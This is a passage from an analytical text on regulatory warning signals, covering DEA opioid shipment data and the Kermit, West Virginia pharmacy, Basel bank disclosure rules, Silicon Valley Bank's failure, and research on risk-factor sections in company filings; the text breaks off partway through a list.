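The public first saw the ARCOS records in July 2019. The Washington Post and the publisher of the Charleston Gazette-Mail, a West Virginia newspaper, had fought in court for a year to get them, over the objections of the companies and the US government (CNN, 2019). The records showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, enough for every person in the country to have 36 pills a year, according to WUSF's *Opioid Epidemic 'Road Map' Shows 76 Billion Pills Distributed* (2019). The count covers sales to pharmacies and practitioners and leaves out other opioids, which made up about a quarter of pill shipments to pharmacies (The Washington Post, 2019).

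Over two years, distributors sent nearly 9 million opioid pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people, according to *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That is about 11,000 pills per resident per year, or 30 a day, which is about 300 times the national average.

That figure overstates the case, because a pharmacy also serves people who live outside the town. But at the national rate of 36 pills per person per year, the pharmacy would have needed 125,000 customers, and all of Mingo County, where Kermit lies, had about 27,000 people. West Virginia has many injured miners and older people, so its need for painkillers may have been higher. The state received more than 780 million of these pills from 2007 to 2012, or about 72 per person per year. Even at that rate, which includes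 pills sold illegally, the pharmacy would have needed more than 60,000 customers.

All these averages were calculated later, but the DEA had its own benchmark at the time. In 2006 it identified 34 pharmacies that were filling orders from illegal websites. They had dispensed an average of 2.9 million doses of hydrocodone each, while the average American pharmacy dispensed about 88,000 a year. The DEA published this comparison in an official notice in April 2009.

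| Measure | Kermit pharmacy | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocodone per year | 3.5 million, from McKesson alone, in 2007 | 88,000 at an average US pharmacy, from all suppliers | 40 |
| Hydrocodone and oxycodone per year | 1.9 million, 2006–2012 | 130,000 to 240,000 at four Rite Aid pharmacies nearby, 2006–2016 | 8 to 14 |

One supplier sent Sav-Rite No. 1 more hydrocodone in 2007 than the average rogue internet pharmacy dispensed in 2006. The Rite Aid figures are lower partly because they run to 2016, when doctors were prescribing less. But the Rite Aid stores were in the same area and had similar patients, so neither mining injuries nor the population's age is likely to explain such a wide gap.

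### What distributors reported

The DEA did put pressure on distributors. From 2005, its officials met with the large companies one by one and showed them which of their customers had placed worrying orders. In 2006 and 2007 it sent every distributor three letters about the rules, and in 2007 and 2008 it reached settlements with the three largest companies over alleged violations.

Reporting was still patchy afterwards. McKesson submitted no suspicious-order reports about West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, then submitted more than 10,000 in under four and a half years. Miami-Luken, a regional distributor, decided which orders were suspicious by "one's feeling" until 2013, according to its chairman.

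Some companies limited what a pharmacy could order but set the limits too high to catch anything. Over two weeks in June 2008, Cardinal raised the monthly hydrocodone limit for a pharmacy in Williamson, near Kermit, from roughly 10,000 doses to 155,000. The files the committee saw contained no explanation for the increase. The pharmacy does not seem to have reached the new limit in the almost three years it applied, so its orders would not have prompted Cardinal to file a report. McKesson's file on Sav-Rite No. 1 contained one document, the owner's declaration that he filled only legitimate prescriptions.

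H.D. Smith, another regional distributor, did better for a while. In April 2008 it told the DEA that two doctors had written 87% of the hydrocodone prescriptions filled at Tug Valley Pharmacy in Williamson. It also reported Sav-Rite No. 1 for the size of its orders. When its staff visited Sav-Rite that November, the owner told them he inferred that some of the pills were probably being diverted to the illegal market, but H.D. Smith kept supplying both pharmacies.

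The company that filed the best reports did not act on them either. The DEA never issued a suspension order against Tug Valley or began proceedings to revoke its registration. In 2009 the authorities raided and closed another pharmacy with the same owner as Sav-Rite No. 1. The DEA let Sav-Rite No. 1 keep its registration for more than two years afterward, during which it received one to two million more doses.

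### Why the DEA did not look

Before 2010 the DEA used ARCOS mainly to strengthen cases against people it already suspected. It told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that technical limits and errors in the data made it hard to search for new suspects. The inspector general said that analysts had to wait up to a year for complete figures because some firms file quarterly. That delay matters for a clinic that opens and closes within months, but much less for a pharmacy like Sav-Rite No. 1, which received enormous quantities of opioids for years.

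The DEA handled suspicious-order reports worse. In 2008 it built a database to hold them, but the regulations required firms to report to local DEA offices, and nobody arranged for those offices to upload what they received. When the inspector general checked, the database held reports from 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. All eight had been caught breaking the rules and had signed agreements to report to headquarters. One manager called the database a "joke". Staff at several local offices could not find the other firms' reports and didn't know they were supposed to keep them.

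The DEA also had few people to follow up on anything. In 2006 it had two diversion investigators, the staff who check registered businesses, for all of West Virginia. That year the state tied with New Mexico for the highest overdose death rate in the country. Nationally, the DEA had 509 of these investigators in 2007 and 511 in 2017, while the number of registered businesses and practitioners grew from 1.29 million to more than 1.7 million.

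Headquarters gave local offices a yearly list of routine inspections and judged them by whether they finished it. One manager's team got 134 suspect pharmacies in her region to surrender their registrations, but the operation was not on the list, and she felt her superiors would rather her team had finished the list.

The DEA also approved the growth in supply. Each year it limits how much of each drug manufacturers may produce, after hearing from the Food and Drug Administration about medical need. It raised the limit for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013 and made no large cut until 2017. Officials who had accepted that the country needed more than four times as much oxycodone may have found large shipments less alarming, though neither investigation shows this.

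### Fewer suspensions

An immediate suspension order stops a business from handling controlled drugs the same day, if the DEA can show an imminent danger to the public. The alternative, an order to show cause, starts a hearing, and the business can keep trading until the DEA's head makes a final decision. Between 2010 and 2017, that decision came an average of nearly ten months after the judge's recommendation.

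| Fiscal year | Immediate suspensions | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The DEA's former head of diversion control told the inspector general that the peak was artificial because two big operations against Florida pain clinics had produced many of the suspension orders. That is partly right, since Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions between 2010 and 2012. But even without Florida there were about 26 a year in that period, compared with about 8 a year from 2013 to 2017.

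A court case probably explains some of the remaining drop. In February 2012 the DEA tried to suspend one of Cardinal's warehouses, but a federal judge blocked the order because he saw no imminent danger in the evidence. He ruled for the DEA later that month, after its lawyers presented evidence they had left out the first time. He is also said to have complained that the agency was cutting corners. The DEA's lawyers then wanted more proof from investigators before approving an order, often including testimony from a medical expert. A former acting head of the agency called relations between the lawyers and the investigators "toxic", and some investigators stopped bringing cases. Federal prosecutors also often asked the DEA to hold off while they prepared criminal charges.

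The decline was nearly complete by 2014, so the law that press coverage often blames, the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, can't have caused it. Congress passed that law in April 2016. It requires the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious harm or drug abuse before suspending a business. The DEA continued to issue suspensions under the law, including as many in fiscal 2018 as in the previous three years combined. But the law may have made ARCOS less useful, because shipments from a year ago are weak evidence of an immediate threat.

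### The DEA's and the distributors' answers

The DEA gave the inspector general other reasons for the decline in suspensions: doctors were writing fewer prescriptions, more businesses had surrendered their registrations voluntarily, and its investigators had lacked training. Fox Business' *DEA response to opioid crisis questioned in new Inspector General report* quotes the agency's public statement, which stressed recent progress. DEA officials conceded to the House committee that the agency could have done more in West Virginia, particularly between 2006 and 2009.

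Distributors say they don't create demand, and that they fill orders from licensed pharmacies, which fill prescriptions from licensed doctors. In a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), the chairman of the House subcommittee that questioned them replied that the law also requires distributors to know their customers. Opioid manufacturers made a related argument in court by pointing to the DEA's own production ceilings, according to Quartz's *DEA oversight of pharmacies failed as US opioid crisis worsened*.

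Distributors have a stronger complaint about feedback. They told the committee that the DEA gave them little guidance and did not explain how it used their reports. The agency also generally did not tell them which customers it suspected, out of concern for due process. A distributor that sold a pharmacy a modest amount might therefore not know that five others were doing the same. But this does not excuse McKesson's deliveries to Kermit, which alone were 36 times the limit in its own monitoring programme.

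### The four tests

The DEA's ARCOS database recorded the Kermit shipments, and the records were specific, naming the pharmacy and the drug. The shipments could also be distinguished from ordinary ones, and the evidence for this is far better than in the earlier cases. ARCOS covers every pharmacy that bought these drugs, including the ordinary ones, whereas investigators of Enron or the 737 MAX had no count of similar warnings that came to nothing.

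Neither investigation reported how many of the pharmacies that bought 20 or 40 times the average had a good reason, such as supplying cancer clinics or nursing homes. The DEA would have needed to rule out such reasons before suspending anyone, but an investigator could have done so by visiting the pharmacy and checking its prescriptions.

Whether the data passed the fourth test, time, depends on which victims are considered, because an epidemic has no single date like a crash or an explosion. An analyst who added up the 2006 figures in late 2007 would have been too late for people who had already died or become addicted, but early for everyone who started later. The DEA's technical problems before 2010 partly excuse the delay, but it had done the same calculation for the internet pharmacies. Of the cases so far, this is probably the clearest example of a late response to a report that was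 true, stood out and reached an agency with the power to act.

It is harder to say how many lives an earlier response would have saved. The Post found that counties with higher pill shipments had higher opioid death rates, according to a summary by IRE (2019), an association of investigative journalists. This is consistent with the pills causing deaths, though poverty and workplace injuries might have raised both. Cutting off supply can also push people who are already addicted towards heroin, and a presidential commission thought it plausible that this happened. Both the link to deaths and the heroin risk favour acting in 2007, when fewer people were addicted, over acting in 2013.

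### What the data achieved in court

ARCOS gave the DEA little early warning, but it was very useful for holding companies to account. Thousands of local governments, states and others sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacy chains, and a federal judge in Ohio ordered the DEA to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the data. The lawyers could then show how many pills each company had sent to each county. KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade* (2019) reported that six companies had distributed 75% of the 76 billion pills.

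In 2021 the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. The formula for dividing the money among the states took into account how many opioids each had received.

Plaintiffs who used the figures did not win every case. In July 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia ruled for the same three companies in a suit by the city of Huntington and its county, accepting their main defence that doctors' prescriptions had driven the volume. An appeals court revived the suit in 2025.

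### Since the SUPPORT Act

In October 2018 Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, a broad law on opioids. It put a definition of suspicious orders into statute and required the DEA to set up a central database of suspicious order reports and share ARCOS figures with distributors. A distributor can now look up how many other companies supply a pharmacy and how much they send, so it has much less excuse for not knowing about a pharmacy's other suppliers.

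GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) found that the DEA's systems still could not analyse transactions in real time, and suggested using algorithms to pick out unusual patterns. A GAO official told Federal News Network that suspicious-order reports were still split between paper and electronic files, and that it was unclear who would analyse them. GAO also asked the DEA to fix limitations in the lookup tool for distributors. The DEA mostly agreed with the recommendations, according to HSToday.

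No World Borders' *Controlled Substances Act* describes a rule that the DEA proposed in November 2020 to clarify what a distributor must do when an order looks suspicious. The rule was still a proposal at the end of 2024.

The 2021 settlement went further than the regulations. It requires the three distributors to pool their data in an independent clearinghouse, so that each can see a pharmacy's total purchases, and to refuse orders above set limits. Pharmacists have since complained that the limits stop them from filling ordinary prescriptions, including those for drugs that treat addiction.

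## Bank risk reports and the market before 2008 and in 2023

Investors who read a bank's risk report can sell their shares, refuse to lend, or lend only at a higher interest rate, but they cannot suspend the bank as the DEA can suspend a pharmacy. International regulators thought pressure from investors could still be a useful check on banks, and in 2004 they wrote it into their rules.

### The three pillars

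The rules were Basel II, a set of standards from the Basel Committee, and they had three parts, called pillars.

- Pillar 1 sets a minimum for capital, the money from shareholders and some long-term investors that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.
- Pillar 2 has supervisors review how each bank assesses its own risks.
- Pillar 3 makes banks publish figures on their capital and risks.

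Pillar 1 gives each of a bank's assets a weight, such as zero for the safest government bonds and 100% for an ordinary business loan, and requires the bank to hold capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Basel II let large banks calculate many of the weights with their own models, so outsiders had more reason to check the results.

A Pillar 3 report breaks down a bank's capital, its risk-weighted assets and its loans by region, industry and maturity, and describes the models behind the figures. Morgan Stanley's *Basel III Pillar 3 Disclosures Report* (2017), for example, lists $371 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which $172 billion came from credit risk, $84 billion from market risk and $115 billion from operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud or failed systems). Auditors did not check the report, nor did the rules require it.

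Regulators expected these reports to create market discipline, which is pressure from investors and lenders who charge more, or withdraw their money, when they see more risk. A bank that expects this has a reason to take fewer risks.

### What market discipline needs

Andrew Crockett's *Market discipline and financial stability* (2001) set out four conditions for market discipline to work. Crockett was head of the Bank for International Settlements at the time, which serves central banks and hosts the Basel Committee.

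1. Investors have enough information. Crockett thought firms tend to publish too little, because they bear the cost while the benefits go to everybody.
2. They can process it. Even with good data, the value of an asset depends on guesses about the future, and investors tend to make the same wrong guess together.
3. They have a reason to use it. A lender who expects a government rescue has little reason to study the bank.
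4. They have a way to act on it, early and gradually enough to do some good.

Crockett also thought that markets compare one bank with another fairly well but are poor at judging when the whole system is in danger. Measures of risk, such as the extra interest that weaker borrowers pay, tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom. He said this in May 2001, before the events of 2007, drawing on earlier crises in the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia.

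Sowerbutts, Zimmerman and Zer (2013), in *Banks' disclosure and financial stability*, used Crockett's list to examine 50 of the world's largest banks. They read annual reports for every second year from 2000 to 2012 and checked for 14 items, such as how much funding was short-term and what guarantees the bank had given. Average scores rose over the period, most sharply for disclosure of how banks valued their assets, which began to improve in 2008. British banks had disclosed less than their foreign peers before the crisis.

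The scores record only whether an item appears, not how well it is disclosed, and the article does not compare banks' scores with how they fared. Its claim that poor disclosure contributed to the crisis therefore depends on a separate argument, that investors stopped lending to both sound and weak banks because they could not tell them apart.

Sowerbutts and her co-authors found problems with the other three conditions too. The annual reports of major British banks averaged more than 300 pages, over three times the average for British companies. In 2012, credit ratings that allowed for a government rescue were nearly three notches higher than the same banks' ratings without it, so many lenders had reason to worry less about the bank than about the government behind it. The ratings data start in 2008, so they can't show how much investors counted on rescues before the crisis. As for power,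 shareholders can vote out managers but often gain from risk, because they keep the profits and can lose only their stake. Bondholders want less risk but have no vote.

### Too late to be tried

Most Pillar 3 reports did not exist when the crisis began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The Basel Committee publishes Basel II |
| August 2007 | Investors stop renewing the short-term debt of banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles |
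| 2008 | Basel II takes full effect in Britain |
| September 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails |
| March to May 2009 | Large European banks publish reports for 2008, the first for most of them |
| Second quarter of 2014 | Eight large American banking groups begin publishing capital ratios based on their own models |

The European dates come from *Assessment of banks' Pillar 3 disclosures* (2009), a review of 25 large banks by the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS). A few of them had applied Pillar 3 a year earlier. The review left out American banks because the United States had not yet implemented Basel II. The American date comes from the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014). American investors already had ample data from the quarterly reports that listed banks filed in a standard format, but they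 did not have Pillar 3 reports.

So it is wrong to say that Pillar 3 failed to warn of the 2008 crisis. For most banks it was never tried.

The disclosure might not have helped much even if it had started on time. CEBS found the first reports hard to compare, because banks chose their own formats and some spread the information across several documents. Many gave too little data to compare their models' past predictions with the losses that followed, which is what an outsider would most need to judge the models. The original requirements on off-balance-sheet vehicles were also weak, and the Basel Committee strengthened them only in 2009. Reports also help only if people read them, and in Australia, Banking Day's *Quarterly disclosures little read* noted that the new reports for December 2008 were attracting little attention, even during a global banking crisis.

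### What the capital ratios showed

Banks had been publishing capital ratios for years under the earlier Basel rules. In *Capital Discipline* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared 33 large international banks, some of which needed government support in the crisis. Before Lehman failed, the banks that later needed support had reported almost the same ratios of core capital to risk-weighted assets as the others, and if anything slightly higher ones.

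Individual cases fit this pattern. At the end of June 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock received permission to use its own models under Basel II, and in July it announced a larger dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Five days before its bankruptcy, Lehman estimated its core capital at about 11% of risk-weighted assets, well above what regulators required.

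A simpler measure, capital divided by total assets with no weights, did better. It is the inverse of the leverage ratio used earlier for Lehman, so a higher figure is safer. Two hypothetical banks show how the measures can differ, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated mortgage securities, weighted at 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Business loans, weighted at 100% | 20 | 80 |
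| Risk-weighted assets | 36 | 84 |
| Capital | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Capital / risk-weighted assets | 10% | 10% |
| Capital / total assets | 3.6% | 8.4% |

If the securities lose 5% of their value, Bank A loses $4 billion and is insolvent, while Bank B loses $1 billion and stays solvent. The weighted ratio made the two banks look equally safe because it counted the securities as safe. The simple ratio can also mislead. If the securities hold their value and the business loans lose 10%, Bank A still has $1.6 billion of capital and Bank B only $0.4 billion.

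The losses of 2007 and 2008 began in assets that the rules treated as safe, which made the simple capital ratio a better guide than the risk-weighted one. *Bank Capital* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, 2013) found that, across several countries, shares in better-capitalised banks had higher returns during the crisis. In the working-paper version, the link was stronger for the simple ratio than for the weighted one, and strongest among larger banks and those with less capital. Before the crisis, differences in capital had little effect on returns. Investors had the simple ratio, or could work it out from any balance sheet, but seem to have ignored it until the losses came.

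Even the capital in these ratios was sometimes weaker than it looked. Banks could count some hybrid debt as capital, and their reports did not always show how much. The Global Treasurer's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Final Rules for Banks on Disclosure* (2012) describes the committee's view that this could have hidden how much banks relied on capital that did not absorb losses well enough.

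According to the World Bank's *Global Financial Development Report 2013*, Bartlett (2012) argued that better-designed disclosures combined with basic credit modelling would have made the dangers behind two recent banking crises much easier to detect. Because Bartlett worked backwards from known crises, his model would also need testing on banks that stayed healthy.

### What prices showed

Market prices are a more direct test of market discipline, because they reflect what readers concluded from all the information they had. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and its price should rise as lenders become worried. Sowerbutts and her co-authors show that the average price for six large British banks rose sharply during the crisis. The *Turner Review* (2009), a report by the head of Britain's financial regulator, shows that the price of insuring large financial firms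 had been falling since 2002 and was at its lowest in the early summer of 2007, a few weeks before the run on the vehicles. Crockett had described this pattern six years earlier.

The low prices in 2007 may have reflected a correct expectation that governments would rescue the banks, even if the market misjudged the banks themselves. A credit default swap pays out if the lender doesn't get paid, and governments rescued most of the large banks that got into trouble. Ordinary bondholders of Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, two British banks that the government bailed out, got their money back. Whatever the reason for the low prices, they would have given a supervisor no early warning.

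Share prices did somewhat better, because shareholders can lose heavily even in a rescue. In Haldane's sample, measures of capital based on share prices separated the two groups well before Lehman failed, though much of that signal came after the mortgage market had begun to deteriorate.

### The committee's own verdict

The Basel Committee's *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015) concludes that the old framework, even after the changes of 2009, "failed to promote the identification of a bank's material risks" and that the reports did not let investors compare banks properly. This fairly describes the reports banks published from 2009 on, but few Pillar 3 reports existed before the crisis. Calver and Owladi (2017), in *Pillar 3 disclosures*, quote the verdict and note that Basel II took full effect in Britain only after the crisis had started.

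The committee's main remedy was standard templates. Banks must now fill in fixed tables for the figures that matter most to their capital requirements, but they have more freedom with the rest and can add a commentary. They must publish the report at the same time as their accounts, and a senior officer must confirm in writing that the bank followed its internal controls. For credit risk, Calver and Owladi count five flexible tables under Basel II, and five flexible and ten fixed tables afterwards. Large banks first reported this way for the end of 2016.

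The templates should make banks easier to compare, but they also make the reports longer, and the largest British banks' Pillar 3 reports had already been growing steadily since 2008. Most of the tables also explain the risk-weighted figures, which had not distinguished well between strong and weak banks. Basel III, the rules that followed the crisis, partly dealt with this by adding a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, with no risk weighting.

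### The case for keeping quiet

Some economists think banks should not publish everything, even if investors could understand it. In *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017), Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton, Bengt Holmström and Guillermo Ordoñez argue that secrecy is part of what makes a bank deposit useful as money.

Suppose a bank's loans will be worth either $120 or $80 per depositor, with equal chances. While nobody knows which, a claim on the bank is worth $100, and its owner can use it to pay a $100 bill. If the bank reveals the value in advance, the claim is worth $120 half the time and $80 the other half. The average is still $100, but half the time the owner can't pay the bill, so the disclosure has made depositors worse off even though it was accurate and free.

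Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, apply a similar argument to stress tests, in which supervisors estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. They accept that publishing the results can improve market discipline, but argue that it can also destroy this kind of risk sharing, push managers to try to look good on the test instead of lending soundly, and lead investors to put too much weight on a public number and all run at once.

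The strongest reply to the case for secrecy is that the information usually gets out. In August 2007, investors who had not known or cared what the vehicles held learned that some held bad assets, and they stopped lending even to many that held none. Secrecy protects a weak bank for a while and then puts sound ones at risk. The United States addressed this problem in May 2009 by publishing the results of stress tests on 19 large banks. Sowerbutts et al. cite William Dudley, then head of the New York Fed, who thought publication restored confidence and made it easier for banks to raise capital. But the Treasury had promised capital to any of the banks that could not raise it, so investors were reacting to the promise as well as to the data. European supervisors published their own stress test results in July 2010 and passed Allied Irish Banks, which needed a further rescue within months.

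Both sides agree on some cases. An emergency loan from the central bank may start a run on the borrowing bank if it becomes public that day, and the Bank of England's researchers, who generally favour disclosure, accept that such figures should come out late or not at all. A bank that reports its weaknesses in calm times gives investors a chance to respond gradually, but investors didn't do so when Silicon Valley Bank reported its main weakness in a calm period.

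### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, took deposits from technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as money poured into start-ups, and it put much of the new money into long-term mortgage bonds backed by the US government. The bonds had almost no risk of default, but they paid low fixed rates, and during 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4%.

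When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more. American accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company carried $91 billion of bonds this way. Their duration (roughly, the average time to repayment) was about six years, so each rise of one percentage point in market rates cut their value by about 6%. Their market value was $76 billion, and the $15 billion difference was almost as much as the company's whole equity, about $16 billion.

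All of this was public, and the balance sheet itself gave the market value in brackets beside the cost. In a November 2022 filing, the company had already reported an unrealised loss of $15.9 billion at the end of September, against total equity of $15.8 billion.

A few people noticed. Jonathan Weil, the reporter who had questioned Enron's profits in 2000, pointed out the comparison in the Wall Street Journal that November. In January 2023 the investor William Martin, who was betting against the shares, described the problem on Twitter. In February the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart wrote that the bank had been technically insolvent the previous quarter. Most investors were calmer. The share price rose in January, and the company kept a solid credit rating from Moody's until 8 March.

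The loss was arguably no cause for alarm, because government-backed bonds pay out in full at maturity and the bank would never realize the loss if it could hold them until then. It could do that only if depositors kept their money in the bank, and about 94% of deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. The owners of those deposits had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

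A warning needs to stand out from similar ones. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, by Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, estimated the market value of the assets of more than 4,800 American banks. About 10% had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, so the losses alone would have pointed to hundreds of banks, nearly all of which survived. Only about 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits, and a reader who looked at both figures together would have had a short list. The paper appeared after Silicon Valley Bank failed, so it shows that the data were good enough, but not that anyone would have chosen those two figures beforehand.

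On 8 March 2023 the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise $2.25 billion of capital. The next day its shares fell 60% and depositors withdrew $42 billion. By the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, depositors had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits.

The November filing gave readers about four months to act, which was enough time for shareholders to sell. The right response for depositors is less clear. A single company that moved its money in December would have protected itself, but if many had done so, the bank would have failed that month. Crockett had worried that market discipline comes too late and then all at once, and the bank's failure was an extreme case of this.

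Supervisors could have privately pressed the bank to raise capital or sell bonds while its depositors were calm, without starting a run, but the rules gave them no automatic trigger. The bank reported a healthy core capital ratio of about 12% of its risk-weighted assets because the rules for banks of its size left these losses out. *What the financial crisis teaches us about bank disclosure and loss recognition* argues that timely accounts make the system more stable only if capital rules push banks to act when they first recognise losses.

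The Federal Reserve's review, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published on 28 April 2023, put the first blame on Silicon Valley Bank's managers and board. In 2022, for example, they responded to warnings from the bank's own interest-rate model partly by changing the model's assumptions. The review criticized the Federal Reserve's supervisors nearly as strongly, for not grasping how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and for not making it fix known problems quickly enough. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had seen weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022.

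Barr also blamed looser rules that the Federal Reserve had adopted in 2019 and a cultural change that made supervisors slower to act. These claims are more open to dispute because he was judging decisions made under his predecessor. Another governor, Michelle Bowman, objected that the rest of the board was not involved in the review. It is not disputed that supervisors intended to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk but had not finished the paperwork when it failed.

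## Whether warnings in company filings predict trouble

Researchers identified the two telling figures in Silicon Valley Bank's accounts only after it had failed. A fairer test is to check whether, among all companies, those with worrying filings did worse. Finance and accounting researchers have run many such tests in the United States, because nearly all listed companies there have had to publish a section on their risks since December 2005.

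### Why the risk sections sound alike

The SEC told companies to list "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky" in their annual reports. Companies must update the list in their quarterly reports if something important changes. The smallest companies are exempt.

Lawyers draft the risk sections of company filings with lawsuits in mind. A 1995 law protects a company that makes a wrong forecast if it published meaningful cautions alongside it, and investors can sue over a foreseeable problem that the company left out. Companies therefore have strong reasons to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). Adding a general risk takes only another paragraph, but a specific one may help competitors, and a plaintiff may later quote it to show that managers knew about the problem, so the safest section for the company is a long list of risks that any company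 could face.

Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared risk sections from before and after the SEC made them mandatory. When the section was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. After the rule, their sections and those of other companies became more alike. Readers therefore lost a clue, because choosing to write a careful risk section had been a sign that a company had something to worry about.

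Companies also tend to describe risks as things that "may" happen, which misleads readers if those things have already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this, without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC, Facebook had known since 2015 that someone had misused its users' data, but its filings continued to present misuse as a possibility for more than two years.

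In 2020 the SEC changed its rule to require disclosure of "material" risks, told companies to put generic risks at the end under their own heading, and required a summary if the risk section runs past 15 pages.

### Whether the text reflects real risk

Risk factor sections carry some information despite their boilerplate. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, studied filings from the first years of the rule and found that companies facing greater risk listed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they were more exposed to. The content of the sections was also reflected in how much share prices moved and how investors valued the companies.

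This result is better evidence that companies describe their risks honestly than that their filings give early warning. If a company writes a long section on risk because it is already visibly risky, an investor could have learned much the same from its debts and share price.

Kravet and Muslu (2013) looked at year-to-year changes instead. When a company increased its text about risk, its share price became more volatile and its shares traded more around and after the filing, and analysts' forecasts spread further apart. These effects were weaker for increases that differed from those of other companies in the industry that year. Investors reacted mostly to industry-wide increases, which are of little use for identifying which company in the industry is in danger.

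*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* reports that readers, including analysts who rate companies' risk, benefited more from risk-factor sections that were more specific. Specificity is also one of the four tests for a warning.

Risk disclosures can also reassure investors. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* reports that bigger changes in individual risk factors went with a lower variance risk premium, the extra amount investors pay for options to protect themselves against uncertainty about how much a share price will swing. This need not contradict Kravet and Muslu, since a filing can lead investors to expect larger swings while making them more certain how large those swings will be.

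Evidence from later years is less encouraging. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) compares 2006–2008 with 2009–2014. Share, option and bond prices all reacted in the first period when a company disclosed risks that investors had not expected, but the reactions were significantly smaller in the second. The link between the risk text and a company's later Altman Z-score, which estimates bankruptcy risk from accounting ratios, also weakened.

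Beatty and colleagues found that newly added risks accounted for much of the decline, so paragraphs that companies copy from year to year do not fully explain it. After the crisis the SEC pressed companies for more detail about their risks, and lawyers may have responded by adding paragraphs whether or not anything had changed. The 2006–2008 period may also have been unusual, since investors pay more attention to any mention of risk as a crisis approaches. In either case, the favourable findings about the section's early years may not describe the filings that companies publish now.

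None of these studies selects companies for having failed, so they largely avoid the main problem with case studies. But they mostly measure price movements and averages, and a share price can swing for years without the company failing.

### Companies that rewrite their reports

Most companies write their annual report by editing last year's. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) reasoned that a company that changes a lot of the wording probably has a reason. They used software to go through the complete history of American companies' annual and quarterly reports and score how similar each report was to the one the same company filed a year earlier. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot.

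This strategy earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what investors would expect for bearing ordinary market risks. The changes also predicted lower profits, bad news and bankruptcies. Share prices did not move when the reports came out, which suggests that investors hadn't noticed the changes.

"Lazy Prices" gives the example of Baxter, a medical equipment maker. Its annual report of February 2010 had new passages about the Food and Drug Administration and its drug infusion pumps. That May the agency ordered Baxter to recall as many as 200,000 pumps, and the shares fell. The example shows how a change in wording can carry a warning, but the researchers chose it because they knew how it ended, so the evidence for the paper's claim is the average over all the companies it studied.

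Warnings can predict losses on average even when most of them are false. Suppose 100 companies rewrite their reports, and over the next month 90 of them do as well as everybody else while the other 10 lose 20%. The group loses 2% on average, which is close to the figure in *Lazy Prices*. An investor who bets against all 100 makes money, but an employee who takes the rewritten report as a sign of trouble at their own company has a 90% chance of being wrong.

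Cohen and colleagues used only reports that investors could have read at the time, but hindsight can still affect the choice of method. Researchers who try several ways of measuring similarity and building the portfolio will find that some work better than others, and "up to" refers to the best result. The strategy may also have become less effective once people knew about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns and found that the returns were 58% lower after publication.

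Investors do react to some changes in quarterly reports. According to *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, shares of companies that updated their risk factors during the year did worse around the filing date than shares of companies that did not. A quarterly update may be easier to spot because the company has to present it as an update, while a new paragraph in the annual report appears among many old ones.

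### Bank filings before 2008

Hanley and Hoberg (2019), in *Dynamic Interpretation of Emerging Risks in the Financial Sector*, used a computer to analyze banks' annual filings together and test whether they had given early warning of the financial crisis. Their sample of 10,558 filings from 1997 to 2015 covered nearly 600 listed banks in an average year, including banks that did not fail.

Their main method goes roughly like this:

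1. Software collects the passages about risk from each bank's annual report.
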